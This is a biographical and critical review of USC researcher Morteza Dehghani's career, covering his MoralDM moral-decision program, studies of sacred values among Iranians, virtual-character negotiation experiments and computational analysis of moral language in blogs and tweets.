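# Morteza Dehghani: a career from artificial intelligence at Northwestern to computational social science at USC

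## Who is Morteza Dehghani, and what posts has he held?

Morteza Dehghani is an Iranian-American professor of psychology and computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. He studies moral values and the prejudice and violence they can contribute to, largely by analyzing what people write. His degrees are all in computer science. He first used findings about people to build artificial intelligence (AI), and he holds a chair in psychology because he later began using AI to study people.

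He described the change in an interview that the Society for Personality and Social Psychology published while he was an associate professor. As a graduate student he worked in a laboratory for symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit symbols and rules, and tried to put psychological findings into such programs. He disliked this kind of research enough to think seriously about quitting. Then, as a postdoc among psychologists, he realized he could "do the opposite: use AI in psychology". The change was probably less abrupt than he remembers, since his doctoral thesis already contains experiments with Iranian and American participants.

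### Degrees and posts

The records conflict on when he came to USC. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Morteza Dehghani*, he joined the university's Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) in 2011. But the institute welcomed him as a research staff scientist on August 9, 2010, in a notice titled *Morteza Dehghani Joins the ICT Emotion Group*. The 2010 date is safer because his employer published the notice at the time, while others compiled the encyclopedia entry years later. His USC Dornsife faculty profile, *Morteza Dehghani*, dates the postdoctoral post from 2010 to 2011. That would still fit the notice if, perhaps, the profile follows academic years or he kept a tie to Northwestern University for some months after he moved.

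The sources also conflict on who advised his doctorate. The encyclopedia entry lists two advisers, Ken Forbus and Douglas Medin. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009), Dehghani thanks "my advisor Ken Forbus" and names Medin as a member of his committee. The ICT notice matches the thesis, listing a doctorate under Forbus followed by postdoctoral work for Medin and Scott Atran on culture and sacred values in negotiations. Medin's role in the postdoctoral work may well explain the encyclopedia's error.

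USC's own pages differ on his present rank. His profile lists him as a full professor, the engineering school's directory (USC Viterbi's *Morteza Dehghani*) as an associate professor, and the university's list of experts (USC's *Morteza Dehghani*) as an assistant professor. These are successive ranks, so two of the pages have probably not been updated.

The encyclopedia entry is the only source for his degrees before the doctorate and for the years of his promotions. Its date of 2014 for the assistant professorship is consistent with the spring 2015 issue of *Inside Outside*, the newsletter of USC Dornsife's psychology department, which lists one of his grants in its faculty news. The institute gave his earlier title in March 2012, in *ICT's Morteza Dehghani Wins AFOSR Young Investigator Program Award*. The corrected career history follows.

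| Date | Degree or post | Institution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | BS, computer science | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Encyclopedia entry |
| 2005 | MS, computer science | UCLA | Encyclopedia entry |
| 2007 | MS, computer science | Northwestern | Encyclopedia entry |
| December 2009 | PhD, computer science | Northwestern | Dehghani |
| 2010 (to 2011 on his profile) | Postdoctoral researcher, psychology | Northwestern | USC Dornsife |
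| August 2010 | Research staff scientist | ICT, USC | USC Institute for Creative Technologies |
| By March 2012 | Research assistant professor, also on the computer science faculty | ICT and USC Viterbi School of Engineering | USC Institute for Creative Technologies |
| 2014 | Assistant professor | USC | Encyclopedia entry |
| 2020 | Associate professor | USC | Encyclopedia entry |
| 2023 | Professor of psychology and computer science | USC | Encyclopedia entry |

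Research professorships at American universities usually depend on grant money and offer no path to tenure, so his career as a regular faculty member really began in 2014. He now also directs the Center for Computational Language Sciences, and USC Dornsife lists him as a member of the university's Brain and Creativity Institute. His laboratory, now called the Morality and Language Lab, takes doctoral students from both of his fields.

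Dehghani first worked at USC in ICT, which the US Army set up with the university in 1999. The Department of Defense has remained ICT's main sponsor. Its staff, who have often worked with people from film and video games, build training simulations and "virtual humans", computer characters that talk, gesture and seem to react to the person in front of them. Dehghani joined the group of Jon Gratch and Stacy Marsella, who study emotion, to do basic research on how culture and emotion together affect the way people deal with one another.

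### The ideas behind the work

A few ideas from moral psychology and AI recur from his thesis onward. One is the sacred value, or protected value: a value that people refuse to trade for other goods, especially money, whatever the consequences. Many widows would not sell a wedding ring at any price, and doubling the offer would only deepen the insult. This is awkward for standard economic models, in which people weigh costs against benefits and a good enough offer should always win in the end. Dehghani opens his thesis with that complaint, and in it he treats sacred values together with "quantity insensitivity", a tendency to give little weight to how much is at stake. (Refusing an imaginary offer costs nothing, of course, so sacred values are easier to declare than to prove.)

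Moral dilemmas present a conflict between a utilitarian choice and a deontological one. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, then learns that a food bank is short of staff that day and that she could do more good for more people there. If she goes to the food bank, she makes the utilitarian choice, the one with the best total outcome. If she keeps her promise, she makes the deontological choice, which follows duties and prohibitions that attach to acts themselves, even when the outcome is worse. Usually both principles lead to the same act, so researchers write dilemmas in which they conflict to see which one a person follows.

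Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, explained why one mind might contain both by drawing on two ways of learning that neuroscientists had taken from formal models of reward. One attaches value to an action directly, based on past experience with similar actions. The other works out an action's value from an internal model of what it will cause. On this view, the woman who feels that breaking a promise is simply wrong draws on the first, and the woman who pictures the queue at the food bank draws on the second. But the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe what people choose, and a person can decide to keep a promise by calculating the consequences.

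Qualitative reasoning is the branch of AI that works with rough relations, such as "about equal" or "much larger", instead of exact numbers. A driver with a nearly full tank and a short trip ahead knows there is enough fuel without calculating. This is useful for a program that imitates moral judgment, because nobody can say how many units of value a life has, but most people will agree that it is worth far more than a car. Dehghani used a version of the method to represent sacred values in MoralDM, the program at the center of his thesis.

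Analogical reasoning means solving a new case by matching its structure of relations to that of a known one. A father whose daughter has dented her brother's bicycle and wants to borrow it again may think back to last year's quarrel over a guitar, which also involved an owner, a borrower, some damage and a second request. If a repair and an apology settled that quarrel, he can try them on this one. Because the match depends on these relations, a case that looks quite different may be a better guide than one that looks similar on the surface.

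Moral Foundations Theory, the last of these ideas, is a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For example, if a man burns his country's flag alone in his back garden, he doesn't hurt or cheat anyone, but many of his neighbors would still call it wrong. Under the theory, their objection is about loyalty. Psychologists still argue over how many foundations there are. The theory appeals to people who analyze text by computer because it gives them a short list of categories to program a computer to look for. Jesse Graham, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, was on the USC faculty in Dehghani's early years there, and the two shared three grants.

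### Grants and honors

Dehghani's first large award of his own came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), through a program for researchers within five years of their doctorates. USC Viterbi (2012) reported that the office chose 48 researchers from 220 proposals and gave him $360,000 over three years. He proposed to study how sacred values form and to detect them as they emerge in political or social debates, hoping to predict when conflicts might break out. He planned to draw on both online text and participants from several religious and cultural groups in Iran, India, the United States and other countries.

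Dehghani's other major individual award is a CAREER grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for work on predicting hate crimes. His profile lists it as $711,000 for 2018–2019, which cannot be the whole period because CAREER grants last five years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychological Scientists Recognized With NSF Early-Career Awards*. Grantome, a website that reproduces federal grant records, lists $711,340 under fiscal year 2018, with a budget period from May 1, 2019 to April 30, 2024. The profile's 2018 date presumably comes from the fiscal year.

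Dehghani aimed to predict when virulent hate speech on social media turns into hate crime. The main obstacle is that such crimes are rare, so a method has few cases to learn from and many hateful posts that are not followed by a crime. The data are also sparse and biased. He planned to combine theories of social cognition with natural language processing, the analysis or production of human language by computer. He promised to develop new tools for law enforcement and to look for ways to slow the spread of hate speech.

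Most of the larger sums on his profile went to teams. The table gives the main grants, with the CAREER figures corrected.

| Years | Funder | Subject | Amount | Investigator listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Brain responses to stories framed with sacred values | $1,900,000 | A. Gordon |
| 2012–2015 | AFOSR | Religiosity, culture and decision making | $360,000 | Dehghani (alone) |
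| 2014–2017 | Office of Naval Research | How counterfactual reasoning emerges | $750,000 | H. Moll |
| 2014–2018 | AFOSR | Emotions in teams of humans and machines | $1,200,000 | J. Gratch |
| 2015–2018 | NSF | The spread and impact of moral messages | $640,000 | Dehghani |
| 2015–2018 | Institute for New Economic Thinking | Human nature, cooperation and conflict | $900,000 | A. Damasio |
| 2016–2018 | Army Research Lab | Building networks of knowledge from many kinds of text | $1,400,000 | H. Ji |
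| 2018–2019 | National Institutes of Health | Language variety and fairness in cognitive tests | $450,000 | J. Zevin |
| 2019–2024 | NSF (CAREER) | Predicting hate crimes | $711,340 | Dehghani (alone) |

Including smaller grants from the Templeton Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, the grants on the profile total about $8.8 million. Military agencies supplied about $5.6 million of that, or nearly two thirds, which is less surprising for a researcher who began at ICT. His own share of the military money is smaller than $5.6 million, since all but $360,000 went to projects that list a colleague first.

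The profile's list stops before the 2020s. Neurotree, a database of academic careers, lists Dehghani first on Everyday Respect, a 2022–2023 project about how Los Angeles police officers speak to drivers during traffic stops. The team planned to ask officers and residents what good communication is, have people rate body-camera footage by those standards, and train software on the ratings so it could score many more stops.

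The Society for Personality and Social Psychology made Dehghani a Fellow in 2024, as USC Dornsife announced. According to the encyclopedia entry, he was elected to the Society of Experimental Social Psychology in 2019 and received a Google award for inclusion research in 2022. In *White House Presentation*, USC Dornsife's psychology department announced that he would speak at the White House in May 2024 on morally motivated hate, as part of a federal effort to understand and prevent hate incidents. A White House plan for research on information integrity also cited his group's 2018 article on moralization and violent protest, according to the same announcement.

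### The letter to *Nature*

On November 1, 2022, *Nature* published a letter titled "Iran: amplify voices of persecuted academics". The encyclopedia entry lists six authors, Dorsa Amir, Babak Hemmatian, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Masoud Jasbi, Hajar Yazdiha and Dehghani. Iran was then in its seventh week of nationwide protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman whom the morality police had arrested, and universities were among the main sites of protests and arrests.

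He had taken a public stand on Iranian politics before. He dedicated his 2009 thesis to Mohsen Ruholamini, a young protester who died that summer after his arrest, and to the Green Movement, which protested that year's disputed presidential election. In June 2025 he returned to the subject in a *New York Times* essay titled "The Moral Paralysis Facing Iranians Right Now".

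## What did he build and find at Northwestern?

Dehghani did his doctoral work in Ken Forbus's Qualitative Reasoning Group, which builds programs that use both qualitative and analogical reasoning. The group supplied most of the tools for his thesis: an engine for logical inference, more than a million everyday facts from the Cyc project, and the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds the best match between two descriptions. The matching program follows a theory of analogy published in 1983 by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who sat on Dehghani's thesis committee.

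Dehghani took his subject, the effect of culture and sacred values on decisions, from Medin. Medin was among the psychologists who argued that adding up costs and benefits is only one of several ways people decide. People may also recognize a familiar situation and apply the rule or precedent that goes with it, which is the process MoralDM models. Emmett Tomai and Matthew Klenk, also in Forbus's group, wrote the first papers on the program with Dehghani and Forbus. Rumen Iliev of the psychology department joined them for one paper. In his acknowledgments, Dehghani credits Iliev and Sonya Sachdeva with inspiring him to do research in cognitive psychology.

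### How MoralDM reaches a decision

The thesis follows one dilemma through the program. During a famine, a convoy of food trucks is heading for a refugee camp. Redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. When the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron presented this dilemma to participants in 1999, 63% refused to redirect the convoy.

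No program of the time could reliably turn ordinary English into logic, so an experimenter first rewrote the dilemma in short, plain sentences. Tomai's language software translated these into logical statements and asked the experimenter to choose when a sentence had several readings. The aim was to reduce "tailorability", the risk that researchers who write the logic by hand will describe a case in whatever way produces the answer they want. The experimenter still did some of the interpretation while rewriting, since the new text said outright that the order would cause 100 deaths.

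MoralDM then looks for sacred values by checking each consequence against a stored list. A person's death is on the list, so redirecting the convoy involves a sacred value. The thesis appendix prints ten entries, including the extinction of fish, the clearing of forests and the dismissal of factory workers, which are also the subjects of other dilemmas in the tests. The list may therefore have reintroduced some of the tailoring that the language software was supposed to prevent.

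Next the program compares outcomes by order of magnitude. Dehghani wanted to capture the quantity insensitivity that goes with sacred values. He simplified an existing method so that it has one adjustable tolerance, k, between 0 and 1. Two quantities A and B are almost equal if

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

or, in words, if the gap between them is at most k times the larger magnitude. Take 100 and 1,000, which are 900 apart. At k = 0.2 the rule allows a gap of only 200, so they count as very different. At k = 0.95 it allows 950, and they count as almost equal. A high k therefore describes a person for whom 100 deaths and 1,000 deaths are both simply terrible.

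The thesis's example doesn't follow from this rule. Dehghani gives redirecting the convoy a utility of 900 (1,000 saved minus 100 dead) and doing nothing a utility of −900. He sets k to 1 and concludes that the two are almost equal, but they are 1,800 apart, and with k at 1 the rule allows a gap of only 900. His formulas also don't give a k of 1. They give a starting k of 0 and an adjustment for sacred values of 0, but he states the adjustment as 1.

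The mistake goes back to the first publications. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues used the same example, with the same numbers, in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008) and *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*. In *MoralDM*, the paper with Iliev, they call 150 and −150 almost equal, which would need a k of 2. But the rule can never make a positive and a negative utility almost equal, whatever their sizes.

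The code in the appendix suggests that the program really compared the number of people killed by the order with the number saved. That would make more sense, but if the program ignored the minus sign, there is another problem. The formula sets the starting k at 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, which is 0.9 here. This allows a gap of exactly 900, so 100 and 1,000 start on the boundary. Every other pair of numbers does too, because the starting k multiplied by the larger number always equals the gap between them. A sacred value then raises k and makes the pair almost equal. Under the printed formulas, MoralDM would not redirect the convoy even to save a million people, because the numbers would not affect its decision.

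The program also adjusts k for how the harm is caused. Suppose a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. People are more willing to throw the bomb onto a patio, where it will kill one guest, than to throw one guest onto the bomb. MoralDM imitates this by giving less weight to the number of deaths when the action is done directly to a victim. In the appendix, this adjustment can at most cancel the effect of a sacred value. The pair is then on the boundary, which still counts as almost equal.

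Two modules then work on the case in parallel. One applies rules. If there is no sacred value, or if the outcomes differ by an order of magnitude, it picks the option with the highest total benefit. If there is a sacred value and the outcomes are almost equal, it picks inaction, so the convoy stays on course.

The other module uses analogy, comparing the dilemma with every solved case in memory. It accepts a case as a precedent only if the match scores above a threshold and the outcomes stand in the same order-of-magnitude relation. In the thesis, the intentions behind the two choices must also have the same moral standing. The module then decides by a vote among the accepted precedents. One precedent for the convoy dilemma is a case in which an office could move money from a plant with 50 workers, closing it, to save a plant with 500. The program's earlier solution was to leave the money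 where it was, so this precedent counts as a vote for doing nothing in the convoy dilemma.

If only one module produces an answer, MoralDM uses it. In the 2008 papers, MoralDM always follows the rules when the modules disagree. In the thesis, a very close precedent can override the rules. This change matters for the story experiments described below, because MoralDM would always have recommended the selfish option if it had used the rules alone.

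### How well it did

MoralDM gave the majority's answer in all eight dilemmas of its first test, which came from two psychology papers. Its rules module got all eight right and its analogy module got five. In a second test it matched people on 11 of 12 dilemmas, although the researchers encoded eight of them by hand because the language software could not handle them. This time analogy got 11 right and the rules got eight. For example, the program had no rule that Israeli land is sacred to Israelis, but it solved a dilemma about settlements by matching it to one about a nature preserve.

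In a third test, Dehghani and colleagues examined whether analogy improves with experience. They built 254 case libraries, one for every selection of one to seven of the eight solved dilemmas, and tested each library on the dilemmas left out of it. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the size of the library. The share of wrong answers also rose, from 18% to 25%, so all of the gain came from cases where the module had previously given no answer.

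These tests are very small, and the first is easier than it looks. In all eight dilemmas most people chose the option with the smaller total benefit, so a one-line program that always chose that option would have scored 100%. A better test would have included dilemmas where most people choose the larger benefit. Dehghani also chose the threshold for a good match by trying values from 0.35 to 0.6 on four dilemmas from the test set and keeping the best one, 0.45, so the threshold isn't independent of the tests.

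Dehghani acknowledged other weaknesses in MoralDM. It compared each new case with every stored one, which is slow and unlike how human memory works. In 2015, Forbus and Joseph Blass added a retrieval step that first picks out a few promising cases. MoralDM could also weigh only values of the same kind, such as lives against lives. Dehghani thought it would need emotions to handle trade-offs between, say, lives and land, and he proposed borrowing from a model by Gratch and Marsella, who later became his colleagues at USC.

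### Iranian dilemmas and Iranian stories

Dehghani gave four of the dilemmas to 270 young Iranians, either students at the University of Tehran or people preparing for university. Of these, 67% held human life sacred. By MoralDM's logic, they should have left the convoy alone, but 79% of them redirected it. Among those who held fish species sacred, 81% likewise chose to let some species die out to save others. But in the dilemmas about forests and jobs, most people with sacred values refused to act, as the theory predicts.

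Many participants explained that it is right to sacrifice a smaller group for a larger one. Dehghani concluded that they were not simply being utilitarian, but still held life sacred and came from a culture in which sacrifice has a special standing. When he added a rule for sacrifice, MoralDM matched the Iranians on all four dilemmas. But he wrote the rule after seeing their answers, so the match shows only that the program can be made to fit them. The rule also picks the option with the highest total benefit, as a utilitarian would, so these choices cannot show whether the participants were following a cultural rule about sacrifice or simply being utilitarian. Perhaps the problem is the idea of a sacred value itself, since someone who would never trade a life for money may see nothing forbidden in trading lives for more lives.

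The story experiments are more original. Dehghani suspected that people judge new dilemmas by analogy with the stories they grew up on. He first asked 199 Iranians online to list the best-known moral tales of their culture, and then chose three, all of which praise sacrifice:

- Pourya Vali, a champion wrestler, loses a match on purpose after hearing his poor opponent's mother pray for a victory that would buy a house.
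- Hossein Fahmideh, a boy who has sneaked into the army during the Iran-Iraq war, blows himself up under an Iraqi tank.
- Dehghan Fadakar, a farmer, sets his coat on fire and stands on the railroad tracks to stop a train before it hits a landslide.

Dehghani wrote new versions of each tale with Gentner, Forbus, Sachdeva and Hamed Ekhtiari, who helped collect the data in Iran. Some versions changed only surface details, making the wrestler a ping-pong player or the train a bus. Others changed the moral point, so that the mother wanted the prize for expensive clothes, the boy's commander could call in a strike instead, or the man on the tracks stood to win fame and perhaps cash. The researchers gave the new versions to 364 Iranians and 48 Northwestern undergraduates without showing them the original tales, and asked what the hero should do and whether the story reminded them of another.

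| Original story | Iranians choosing sacrifice: surface changed | Moral point changed | Both changed | Americans choosing sacrifice (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler | 83% | 65% | 82% | 0–7% |
| Boy soldier | 50% | 32% | 45% | 17–33% |
| Farmer | 83% | 56% | 47% | 37–48% |

The Iranians clearly recalled the original tales, with between 43% and 98% naming the right one, depending on the version. As predicted, they chose sacrifice more often when only surface details had changed than when the moral point had changed. Changing who was on which side had a similar effect. When the boy became a Serb attacking Bosnians, most of whom are Muslim, only 30% wanted him to die for his side.

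The prediction was that changing both a story's surface and its moral point would weaken the analogy, but this made little difference for the wrestler and the boy soldier. Dehghani suggests, in an explanation he thought of afterward, that these versions reminded people of other Iranian tales that also praise sacrifice. This is plausible, since the farmer's tale, which Iranian children all read in the same third-grade schoolbook, fits the prediction best.

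A more serious worry is that the changes make sacrifice a worse choice for anyone, Iranian or not. Losing a match on purpose for a woman's new clothes is less admirable than doing it for a family's house, and dying under a tank is hard to justify if a commander can stop the tank by other means. The experiments included Americans to rule this out, and their answers did not differ significantly between versions. But the first two experiments had only about a dozen Americans per version, and for the boy soldier their answers leaned the same way as the Iranians'. The best evidence for analogy is what the Iranians wrote about the original stories. In all three experiments, those who noted deep similarities mostly chose sacrifice, and those who noted deep differences mostly rejected it.

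Dehghani then stored the three tales in MoralDM and reported that its choices matched the Iranians'. It chose sacrifice when only the surface had changed and self-interest in every other version. This captures the direction of the effect, but his earlier tests had measured agreement with the majority. By that standard, the program was wrong in four of the eleven versions, where most Iranians still chose sacrifice. To imitate the Americans, he deleted the tales. The program then chose self-interest every time, although more than a third of the Americans wanted the farmer's counterpart to risk his life.

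The last part of the thesis moves from morality to ecology. Dehghani built a tool for drawing people's ideas of cause and effect as diagrams that a computer can compare, and applied it to interviews with Menominee Native Americans and rural European Americans about food webs. The Menominee adults named more species and more links between them. Software that learned each group's typical pattern could then identify which culture a diagram came from, using far fewer examples than machine learning usually needed at the time.

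### Why model moral judgment at all?

Dehghani gives two reasons in the thesis. The scientific reason is that a researcher has to spell out each step of a theory to write a program, and the program's failures show where the theory is incomplete. The practical reason is that he expected software agents and robots to enter medicine and the military, where they would need to make "morally correct judgments" and to know when a decision is about more than costs and benefits. They would also have to deal with people from many cultures.

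MoralDM aims at the answer most people in a culture would give, and Dehghani counted an answer as correct when it matched the majority. That is the right standard for a psychological model, but it leaves a gap in the practical argument. By that standard, a robot in charge of a food convoy would let 1,000 people die because 63% of a group of participants would have done so, or save them if it had learned from Iranians. Such a model could help a machine predict what people will find outrageous, but someone still has to decide what the machine should do.

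### Iran's nuclear program

While finishing his doctorate and then as a postdoc, Dehghani studied sacred values in the ongoing conflict over Iran's nuclear program. He worked with Medin, Iliev, Sachdeva, the anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges. They published two studies in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*, "Emerging sacred values: Iran's nuclear program" (2009) and "Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program" (2010).

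In the 2009 study they asked Iranians to judge hypothetical deals to end the nuclear program, with or without money added. Among Iranians who considered the program sacred, adding money increased disapproval. In 2010 the group found that penalties could backfire as rewards did, increasing anger as well as disapproval. This held for nuclear energy but not for nuclear weapons. Only a fairly small minority of Iranians treated the program as sacred.

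Earlier work on sacred values had mostly dealt with old disputes over religion and land. The nuclear dispute was recent, so these studies suggest that a policy can become sacred within a few years. They also suggest that negotiators may sometimes do worse with a bigger offer than with a smaller one. But the deals in the studies were imaginary, and a minority can block a real agreement only if it has power. The 2015 nuclear agreement fits either view, since Iran accepted limits in exchange for sanctions relief but kept the right to enrich uranium.

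### The 2025 essay

Dehghani applied the same concept to the war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iran. His *New York Times* essay (Dehghani, 2025) starts from a question he had seen on social media: would you rather have a stranger kill your abusive father, or have your father live and keep abusing your family? The father stands for the Islamic Republic and the stranger for a foreign army.

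He describes a conflict between two sacred values. One is liberation from the regime, which led some dissidents who had suffered prison and torture to see hope in the strikes. The other is self-determination, which for many Iranians rules out freedom won by foreign bombs. In the nuclear studies, the conflict was between a sacred value and money, and people could protect the value by refusing the deal. Here they have no such option because every outcome violates a sacred value, which results in what he calls moral paralysis.

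He argues that foreign calls for regime change make this worse, because they turn a possible ally into the murderous stranger and support the regime's claim to be the nation's only defender. On Bluesky, Dehghani (2025) went further and called the paralysis "a psychological trap set by the Islamic Republic itself". The essay supports the milder claim that the regime has exploited the fear of national collapse for more than 40 years. He asks Iranians to see each other's fierce commitment to the opposing value as another form of love for the country.

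In the essay, he also traces his interest to growing up in Iran during the war with Iraq, when he saw the state use morality to justify prolonging the war. The tale of the boy under the tank comes from that war. He bases his account of how Iranians felt in 2025 on personal conversations and social media posts, so he could not say how many were torn between the two values and how many had picked one.

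## How did his research at USC move from virtual characters to moral language?

Dehghani joined ICT in August 2010 and used its virtual humans to study how culture and emotion affect moral judgment. They gave him a degree of control that psychologists rarely have. A virtual character can repeat a scene exactly and change only its accent, while a human actor would also vary his posture and timing. Within a year Dehghani was also analyzing political blogs, and his research gradually shifted to text.

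### A character with two accents

People who belong to two cultures can shift between two ways of interpreting a situation depending on the cues around them, which psychologists call cultural frame-switching. Earlier researchers had triggered it with national icons or by changing the language of an experiment. In a 2012 paper, *Using Accent to Induce Cultural Frame-Switching*, Dehghani, Khooshabeh and colleagues tested whether an accent alone was enough. They had 52 Americans and 14 Iranian-Americans read a story about a student, Anthony, who visits a classmate's family. Anthony admires a picture, the parents insist that he take it, and he leaves before dinner although they urge him to stay.

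A virtual character then asked each participant to summarize the story, nodding and smiling at suitable moments. Half of the design used an American accent and half an Iranian one, both in Peter Khooshabeh's recorded voice. Participants rated whether it was appropriate for Anthony to leave and whether the parents really wanted him to have the picture. The researchers reasoned that an Iranian frame would make leaving look rude and the gift look sincere. (The second prediction is shakier than the first, since Iranian etiquette also has hosts offer whatever a guest admires without expecting the guest to accept.)

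The Iranian-Americans' answers shifted as predicted. Those who heard the Iranian accent had more faith in the gift and thought it less appropriate to leave, although the difference on leaving narrowly missed significance. The Americans' answers to these two questions did not change significantly. But only about seven Iranian-Americans heard each accent. Dehghani and colleagues calculated that a sample as large as the American one would almost certainly have given a significant result on leaving, but this assumes that the difference they saw in so few people was the true one, which a larger sample would have tested.

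The New Republic's *A Person's Accent Can Change Your Perception of What He Is Saying* described a bigger experiment from a later version of the work. The team showed 80 Chinese-Americans and 62 other Americans a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group. After instructions in a Chinese accent, the Chinese-Americans were more confident that the group was chasing the single fish, an explanation the researchers associate with less individualistic cultures. The accent had the opposite effect on the other Americans, who were more likely to see the single fish as a leader. This is better evidence than the dinner story, though judging the behavior of fish is fairly different from making a moral judgment.

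### Anger and sorrow in a negotiation

The nuclear studies at Northwestern had shown that offering money for something sacred can backfire. In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) looked for something that might work better. They told 332 American online workers to imagine that an earthquake had cut off their town and that they had to divide an aid shipment with another family. The shipment held three packages each of medicine, water, food and money. Both families had a sick baby.

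Participants first said how they felt about giving up the medicine. The 44% who said they should not do so "no matter how great the benefits" counted as holding the medicine sacred. Everyone then exchanged offers with a computer opponent that followed the same hard-bargaining script whatever they did. Only its face varied, looking angry at three fixed points in some negotiations and sad at the same points in others. In a second experiment, with 72 university students, the researchers added a neutral face and asked whether participants held each of the four goods sacred.

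The table gives the average concession, in packages out of three.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the goods | Angry face | Neutral face | Sad face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers (medicine only) | Sacred | 0.03 | Not used | 0.40 |
| Online workers (medicine only) | Not sacred | 0.48 | Not used | 0.24 |
| Students (all goods) | Sacred | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Students (all goods) | Not sacred | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

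Anger works as a bargaining tactic for ordinary goods, as earlier studies had found, but people gave up more of what they held sacred to a sad opponent than to an angry one. For sacred goods, an angry face did not do significantly worse than a neutral one, so most of the difference seems to come from sadness making people more generous. However, the difference between sad and neutral faces just missed significance in the small student sample.

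One result fits poorly with the moral interpretation. Half of the online workers read that the babies had a deadly infection and half that they had a minor cold, but this made no difference to the bargaining. The researchers assigned the faces at random but could not assign sacred values, so people who called the medicine sacred may have differed in other ways. Perhaps they were tougher negotiators, though toughness alone would not explain why they gave way to a sad face. The researchers end the paper by speculating that shared sorrow may have helped the Israeli and Egyptian leaders compromise at the 1978 Camp David talks, during which President Carter took them to the Gettysburg battlefield cemetery.

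Dehghani kept working with virtual characters when he took up text. He and the neuroscientist Jonas Kaplan scanned the brains of people negotiating with the characters. Gratch (2019), in *Social Function of Emotions*, reported that brain activity differed when people believed their opponent was human, and that it could help predict whether they would concede.

### From faces to blogs

In 2010 a plan for an Islamic community center two blocks from the World Trade Center site became a national controversy after a conservative blogger called it the "Ground Zero mosque". Dehghani saw it as another issue that had become sacred within months, like Iran's nuclear program, but this time anyone could read the argument online. *Analyzing Conservative and Liberal Blogs* (Dehghani, Gratch and colleagues, 2011) presented a first analysis. The full study, *Analyzing Political Rhetoric in Conservative and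 Liberal Weblogs* (Dehghani, Sagae and colleagues, 2013), covered 3,449 posts and their comments from five popular conservative blogs and five popular liberal ones.

They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new ones, to tell conservative posts from liberal ones by their words alone. It was right 91.8% of the time. Of the 100 words that best identified each side in this debate, 30% referred to the opposing camp and only 1.5% to the writer's own. Words like "leftist" identified conservative posts, and words like "republican" identified liberal ones.

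The accuracy figure may be inflated because the test posts came from the same ten blogs as the training posts. The classifier may have learned the habits of particular blogs and their regular commenters as well as the language of an ideology. The researchers removed the blogs' names, but a test on blogs not used in training would have been more convincing. When they trained the classifier on one part of the year and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 69%.

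Dehghani and colleagues also counted words over time. Anger words rose in conservative posts up to the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, then fell back. Researchers could not have staged this in a laboratory. Dehghani and colleagues said the main reason to study text was that it lets researchers follow a moral conflict as it develops, among people who don't know they are in a study.

The blog study lacked a way to measure how moral a piece of writing was. Dehghani worked on this problem with Eyal Sagi, a researcher at Northwestern. Their paper *Measuring Moral Rhetoric in Text* (2014) presented a measure that could handle blogs and tweets, and their *Moral Rhetoric in Twitter* (2014) applied it to the US government shutdown of 2013.

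### How a program scores a sentence

The simplest program for measuring moral language counts words from a list for each moral foundation. If the purity list includes "sick" but not "hallowed", the sentence "They want to build on hallowed ground, and it makes me sick" scores about 8% for purity, because one of its twelve words is on the list. "The flu made me sick" scores 20%, with one word in five, even though it isn't a moral statement.

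Wang and Inbar, who study the moral language of politicians, note that such counts can be unreliable and very sensitive to the exact words on the list, especially when those words are rare. They mention Sagi and Dehghani's work as an exception among earlier studies because it did not depend on counting words.

Sagi and Dehghani instead used latent semantic analysis, a method that represents each word by the company it keeps. A program records which words occur near one another in a large body of text and compresses that record into a list of numbers, or vector, for each word. Adding the vectors of a sentence's words gives a vector for the sentence. The program then compares the sentence, *a*, with the vector for a moral foundation, *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

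cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. In a made-up example with only two dimensions, one for religion and one for illness, purity is at (4, 2). A sentence about hallowed ground at (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.99 with purity, while a sentence about flu at (0, 3) has a cosine of 0.45. The real programs use about 100 dimensions without such clear meanings, but the example shows how "hallowed" can count without being on any list. The method still ignores word order, so it doesn't capture who is condemning whom.

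To train a classifier, people label thousands of sentences, and the program learns which patterns go with which labels. With enough examples, it can learn that "sick" means something different after "flu" than after "hallowed ground".

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus supplies such labels. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published it in 2019, with about 35,000 tweets on subjects including the Baltimore protests, Black Lives Matter, the 2016 presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. At least three trained annotators labeled each tweet for the virtue and vice of every foundation, such as care and harm, or as non-moral. The labels record what the annotators saw in a tweet, which may differ from what its writer values. A program trained on them can also learn shortcuts. If most tweets about the hurricane express care, for instance, it may label any tweet that mentions a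 storm as care.

### The laboratory

Dehghani probably founded the Computational Social Science Laboratory (CSSL) around the time he became an assistant professor in 2014. By November 2015, his group had been working for about a year and a half on TACIT, a program that lets social scientists collect and analyze online text without writing code. *A TACIT Understanding* (Paisley, 2015) described a team of two psychology doctoral students and eight computer scientists.

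The laboratory still used its old name in September 2020, when Dawson (2020) wrote about one of its members. USC Dornsife now lists one of Dehghani's doctoral students at the Morality and Language (MOLA) Lab, so the name changed after Dawson wrote. The new name describes the work better, since much of the group's research had long been about morality and language.

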